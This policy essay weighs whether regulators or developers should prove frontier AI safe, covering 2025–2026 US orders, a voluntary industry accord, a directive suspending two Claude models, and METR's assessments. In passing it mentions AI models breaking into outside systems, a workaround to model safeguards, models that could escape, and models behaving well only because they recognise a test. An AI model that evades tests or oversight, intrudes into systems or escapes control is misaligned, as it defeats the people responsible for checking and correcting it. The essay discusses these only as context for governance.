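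The first step is the weak point, because someone who wants the grant makes the initial judgement. The government has two main checks on this. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is material to federal payments under the False Claims Act, which lets the government, or a whistleblower acting for it, sue for three times what a false claim cost. That risk should make university legal departments take compliance seriously.

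The national body is also less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It is independent of the researcher, which matters most here, but an administration that badly wanted an experiment could probably get it done.

A national security claim can speed up the body's review, but the claim has to be about a particular project, and the researcher still has to make the case.

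### The race claim in AI policy

President Joe Biden's 2023 AI order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office in 2025, which removed that duty to produce evidence. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes it as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced models. The order's text directed officials to review those measures and suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI, so a measure could fail the review however much danger it prevented.

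States kept passing their own laws, and the companies used the race with China to argue against them. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome state laws. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws specific to AI. The lobbyists and advertisers quoted earlier used the same argument to support it.

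Differing state rules can be a nuisance, which is a reason to have one national rule, but the moratorium didn't include one. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium at the time. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls overriding the states without any federal law "absurd". The moratorium went further than putting the burden of proof on regulators, because for ten years even a state with excellent evidence of a new danger could have done very little about it unless Congress changed the law.

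The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. After a last-minute compromise collapsed, even Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to drop it, so the margin overstates the opposition. Still, the race claim failed in a Congress where both parties believe in the race. Many of the threatened state laws protected children from harmful chatbots, or musicians from imitations of their voices. The states could easily meet a burden of proof because senators could name victims of these harms, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

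A political fund called Leading the Future has since repeated the race claim in its campaign against the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, saying that laws like his would give China a chance to win. The fund's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. RAISE mainly requires disclosure and safety plans, which Alexander estimates would shorten the country's lead by days. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws. A 2026 White House proposal, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would override them without creating a new regulator.

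### Voluntary testing and a voluntary accord

By spring 2026, the government wanted to know more about what the strongest models could do but didn't want to require companies to show it. In May, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for a new order because he disliked the text. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and that he wouldn't do anything to endanger that lead. He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony.

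As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the central part of the order has national security agencies build a secret benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies then design a process through which developers may volunteer an unreleased model for the government to examine, up to 30 days before release. Section 3(c) rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a compulsory system would need exactly this benchmark. As written, though, the order makes the government do the testing and lets the developer decline to take part, and the model comes out either way.

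The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after a run of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

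- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

This is a sensible way to run a company, and banks do something similar. It is an improvement that the companies now have to produce evidence. But they produce it for their own boards, and the accord doesn't define how safe a model must be. If the auditor finds something alarming and the board does nothing, development continues. Trump called the deal "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "police yourselves". The text mentions that laws might follow. Amodei called the accord "a start", while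 Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Voluntary rules aren't always empty. Just Security notes that companies often sign up to them out of self-interest, and says to look at what each side gains. In this case the companies gained a reply to anyone who wanted a law, and the White House avoided writing one.

### The June order that stopped two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out licensing, his government issued a directive that led Anthropic to take two of the world's most advanced AI models off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's account. On 12 June, it received a directive under export control law to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company switched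 both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a workaround. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account may be too favourable, but the government didn't publish a different one. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

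For those 18 days, the burden of proof was on the developer. By default, nobody could use the models, and Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could sell them again. OpenAI faced a milder restriction, confirming on 26 June that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

The belief that AI decides national power, which is the strategic argument's first premise, doesn't always favour developers. An official who holds it may want models released quickly for fear of losing a race, or held back for fear that foreigners will use a powerful model against American networks. Export controls exist to address the second fear.

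RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) then applied the race claim to the government's own limits on releases, warning that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors win. The warning is fair. If a three-month review by a safety agency would endanger the American lead, a ban on two leading models must endanger it too, and the administration evidently thought the risk worth taking.

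The episode is a poor model for requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe, because Anthropic didn't know what it had to prove or how strongly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suspects that the real motive was the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued that the voluntary order amounted to compulsory approval, and took these events as confirmation. In early August, officials reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Companies can hardly plan to meet an unpublished standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials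 apply it evenly.

| Arrangement | Who produces evidence | Standard | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 pathogen policy | Researcher and institution | Reviewers must find that the work isn't dangerous gain-of-function research | No federal money |
| Proposed moratorium on state AI laws | Nobody | No evidence would have been enough for ten years | Companies go ahead |
| June 2026 order, as written | Government, if the company volunteers its model | Secret benchmark | Release goes ahead |
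| White House accord | Company staff and outside auditors | The company decides | Development goes ahead |
| June 2026 directive | Anthropic | Unstated | No access |

### Who holds the evidence

A burden of proof is fair only if the side that bears it can get the evidence. Frontier AI companies have most of the evidence, including what their unreleased models can do, how often the models misbehave in testing, and how much AI speeds up their research. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other systems. A regulator who had to prove the danger when those warnings were made would have needed documents that only OpenAI had.

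Intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence about China's progress and don't publish much of it. When a company or an official says that a rule would make the country lose its lead, people who disagree usually can't check the claim. Companies and officials can also give a strategic reason for not publishing their evidence, since doing so might help China.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

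That reason may be sincere. A description of how to double the pace of AI research would be valuable to a competitor, and anyone who worries about a race shouldn't want it published. But a company also has ordinary reasons to hide its methods, and a reader who sees only the redacted report can't tell which reason applied. When Anthropic announced the evaluators' access in October, it said it could require only narrow redactions, but these removed most of the best evidence and are hard to describe as narrow.

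In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators like METR can be a real check. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to properly audit the energy company Enron.

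Karpf wrote this in September, and METR's work since then partly answers him. In November, for example, it reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which a captured auditor would probably not have published. Karpf is on stronger ground about METR's lack of authority. METR can say that progress is too fast, but it can't make anyone slow down, and it depends on the company for its access. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI wants companies to be legally required to report incidents, with investigators who can look into the serious ones.

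Secrecy limits public debate, but it doesn't have to stop a company from proving its case to reviewers in private. Under the pathogen policy, reviewers see proprietary and security-sensitive details that the public doesn't, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies can give them information. The national body publishes an annual report on its recommendations with the sensitive parts left out. An AI agency could work the same way and ask for intelligence about China on the same terms. If a company said that a review would make the country lose its lead, officials could check the claim without publishing anything useful to China.

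### Proposals to put the burden on developers

The most direct proposal is *Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues. They would require anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk AI system to show in advance that the system keeps the risk of major disasters below a limit set by a regulator. The idea comes from industries like nuclear power, where an operator has to make a safety case before starting a reactor. The evidence would include how the model behaves in tests, what researchers can see of its internal workings, and how the developer trained it. The developer would also have to show that it can protect the model from theft and respond to an emergency.

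All three parts of the burden then fall on the developer, and the default is that the system stays off. The standard is the difficult part, because nobody has failure rates for an AI system cleverer than its testers. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps will fail because they have run thousands of pumps for decades. A clever enough AI system might also behave well only because it recognises the test. If a regulator set a strict numerical limit today, an honest developer might have no way to meet it, and the rule would amount to a pause. Some supporters would be happy with a pause, but they should argue for it openly.

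In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined a more detailed scheme, a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the law's five principles. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, since a model can escape or be stolen before anyone sells it. The government, or testers it licensed, would examine models and could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to help build its successor. An agency would block models whose abilities had grown faster than their safeguards.

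Parekh calls the power to block training "something close to a license to train". Amodei also wants a defined administrative process to keep the government from making arbitrary and secretive decisions, an understandable concern after what happened to his company in June.

The waiting period is unusual because nobody has to prove anything. The company waits whether or not the model is dangerous. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which it can still use the model for safety and security work.

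A lab that had to wait 75 days would lose much less than 75 days of progress, because its researchers could go on using the previous model. The difference matters if the American lead is only six to twelve months. Suppose a lab trains three such models a year, so it can't use its newest model for this work for 225 days. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, the lab gets as much done in those 225 days as it would in about 188 days with the new model, a loss of 37 days a year. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the lab loses about 112 days. The rule therefore slows a lab most when AI is speeding up its own development most, which is when Amodei wants to slow it down.

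Amodei still puts some of the burden of proof on the pessimists. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Under that policy, Anthropic continues until someone convinces it that safety is impossible, and Anthropic decides whether they have. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing the point, that careful work can make the risks very small.

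In an OpenAI essay published the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards prove effective. This puts the burden of proof on developers more firmly than Amodei's sentence does. But Parekh notes that they specify no government role or means of enforcement, so each company would presumably judge its own proof.

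The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban differs from a burden of proof because even a developer with good evidence of safety would have to persuade Congress to change the law. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would make some of today's AI illegal. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

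Another option is liability, which lets a company go ahead by default and requires the injured person to prove the case afterwards. Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with every regulation. Liability works tolerably well when someone is alive to sue and the company has enough money to pay, but neither is certain after a catastrophe. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz think liability isn't enough alone.

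### The case for leaving it with regulators

The strongest reason for leaving the burden of proof on regulators is that nobody can prove a general-purpose technology is safe. Anthropic's June statement says that its testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and that perfect resistance is probably impossible at present. A company that had to prove its product posed no serious risk could never release anything, and the same would have been true of electricity or the internet.

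Regulators also tend to notice the harm from approving something dangerous more than the harm from delaying something useful. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, there are hearings and lawsuits, but patients who die because an approval took three years too long rarely learn that the drug could have saved them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs in the United States had fallen by more than half after Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962. An AI agency would have the same incentive to be slow.

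About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a rule that delays it by three months would result in 1.5 million more deaths, without counting any strategic loss. But human extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so the same delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by about one in 5,000. Nobody can prove or disprove a change in risk that small. Whichever side has the burden of proof will therefore lose the argument, which is why people dispute so fiercely who should bear it.

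Early rules may also address the wrong problems. Amodei conceded in June that it was hard even for people who wanted good policies to design them while AI's most radical effects were still in the future and nobody knew exactly what they would be. Leicht (2026) similarly complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has yet worked out what the proposals to slow down would mean in practice. He also thinks that if nobody develops good mechanisms now, governments will adopt a bad one when something frightens them.

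A government veto over AI models could also be abused. The James Madison Institute argues that if the White House had to approve every model, it could demand concessions from companies that depended on its approval for revenue, and might start by asking for safety and end by controlling what the models can say. This risk is plausible. If Transformer's suspicion is right, officials used a security power in June 2026 to punish a company they disliked. Published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder, but the June directive came with no published standard.

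Defenders of the current default add that a lost lead might be permanent, whereas a government can always regulate later. The same reasoning also supports restraint, because a government can repeal a mistaken rule but nobody can recall an open-weight model or restore a collapsed civilisation. Since both sides warn of an irreversible loss, the comparison depends on how likely each loss is. For the lead to be lost permanently, a rival would have to gain a decisive advantage and keep it, and there is little evidence that leads last that long.

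"Regulate later" also depends on having time to do so. Amodei warned in June that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses. Not regulating is supposed to be a temporary default until somebody produces the evidence, but it becomes the policy in practice when the technology moves much faster than the legislature.

Most of these objections are to standards that are too strict or officials who have too much discretion. They are much weaker as objections to requiring companies to produce evidence. Testing a model and showing the results to a competent agency would not delay a cure by three years, and it would give regulators evidence they now lack. A legislature could require this of every frontier developer and still let most models go ahead by default. It could reserve the stricter default for cases where a mistake would be hardest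 to undo, such as releasing a model's weights or letting it direct the training of its successor.
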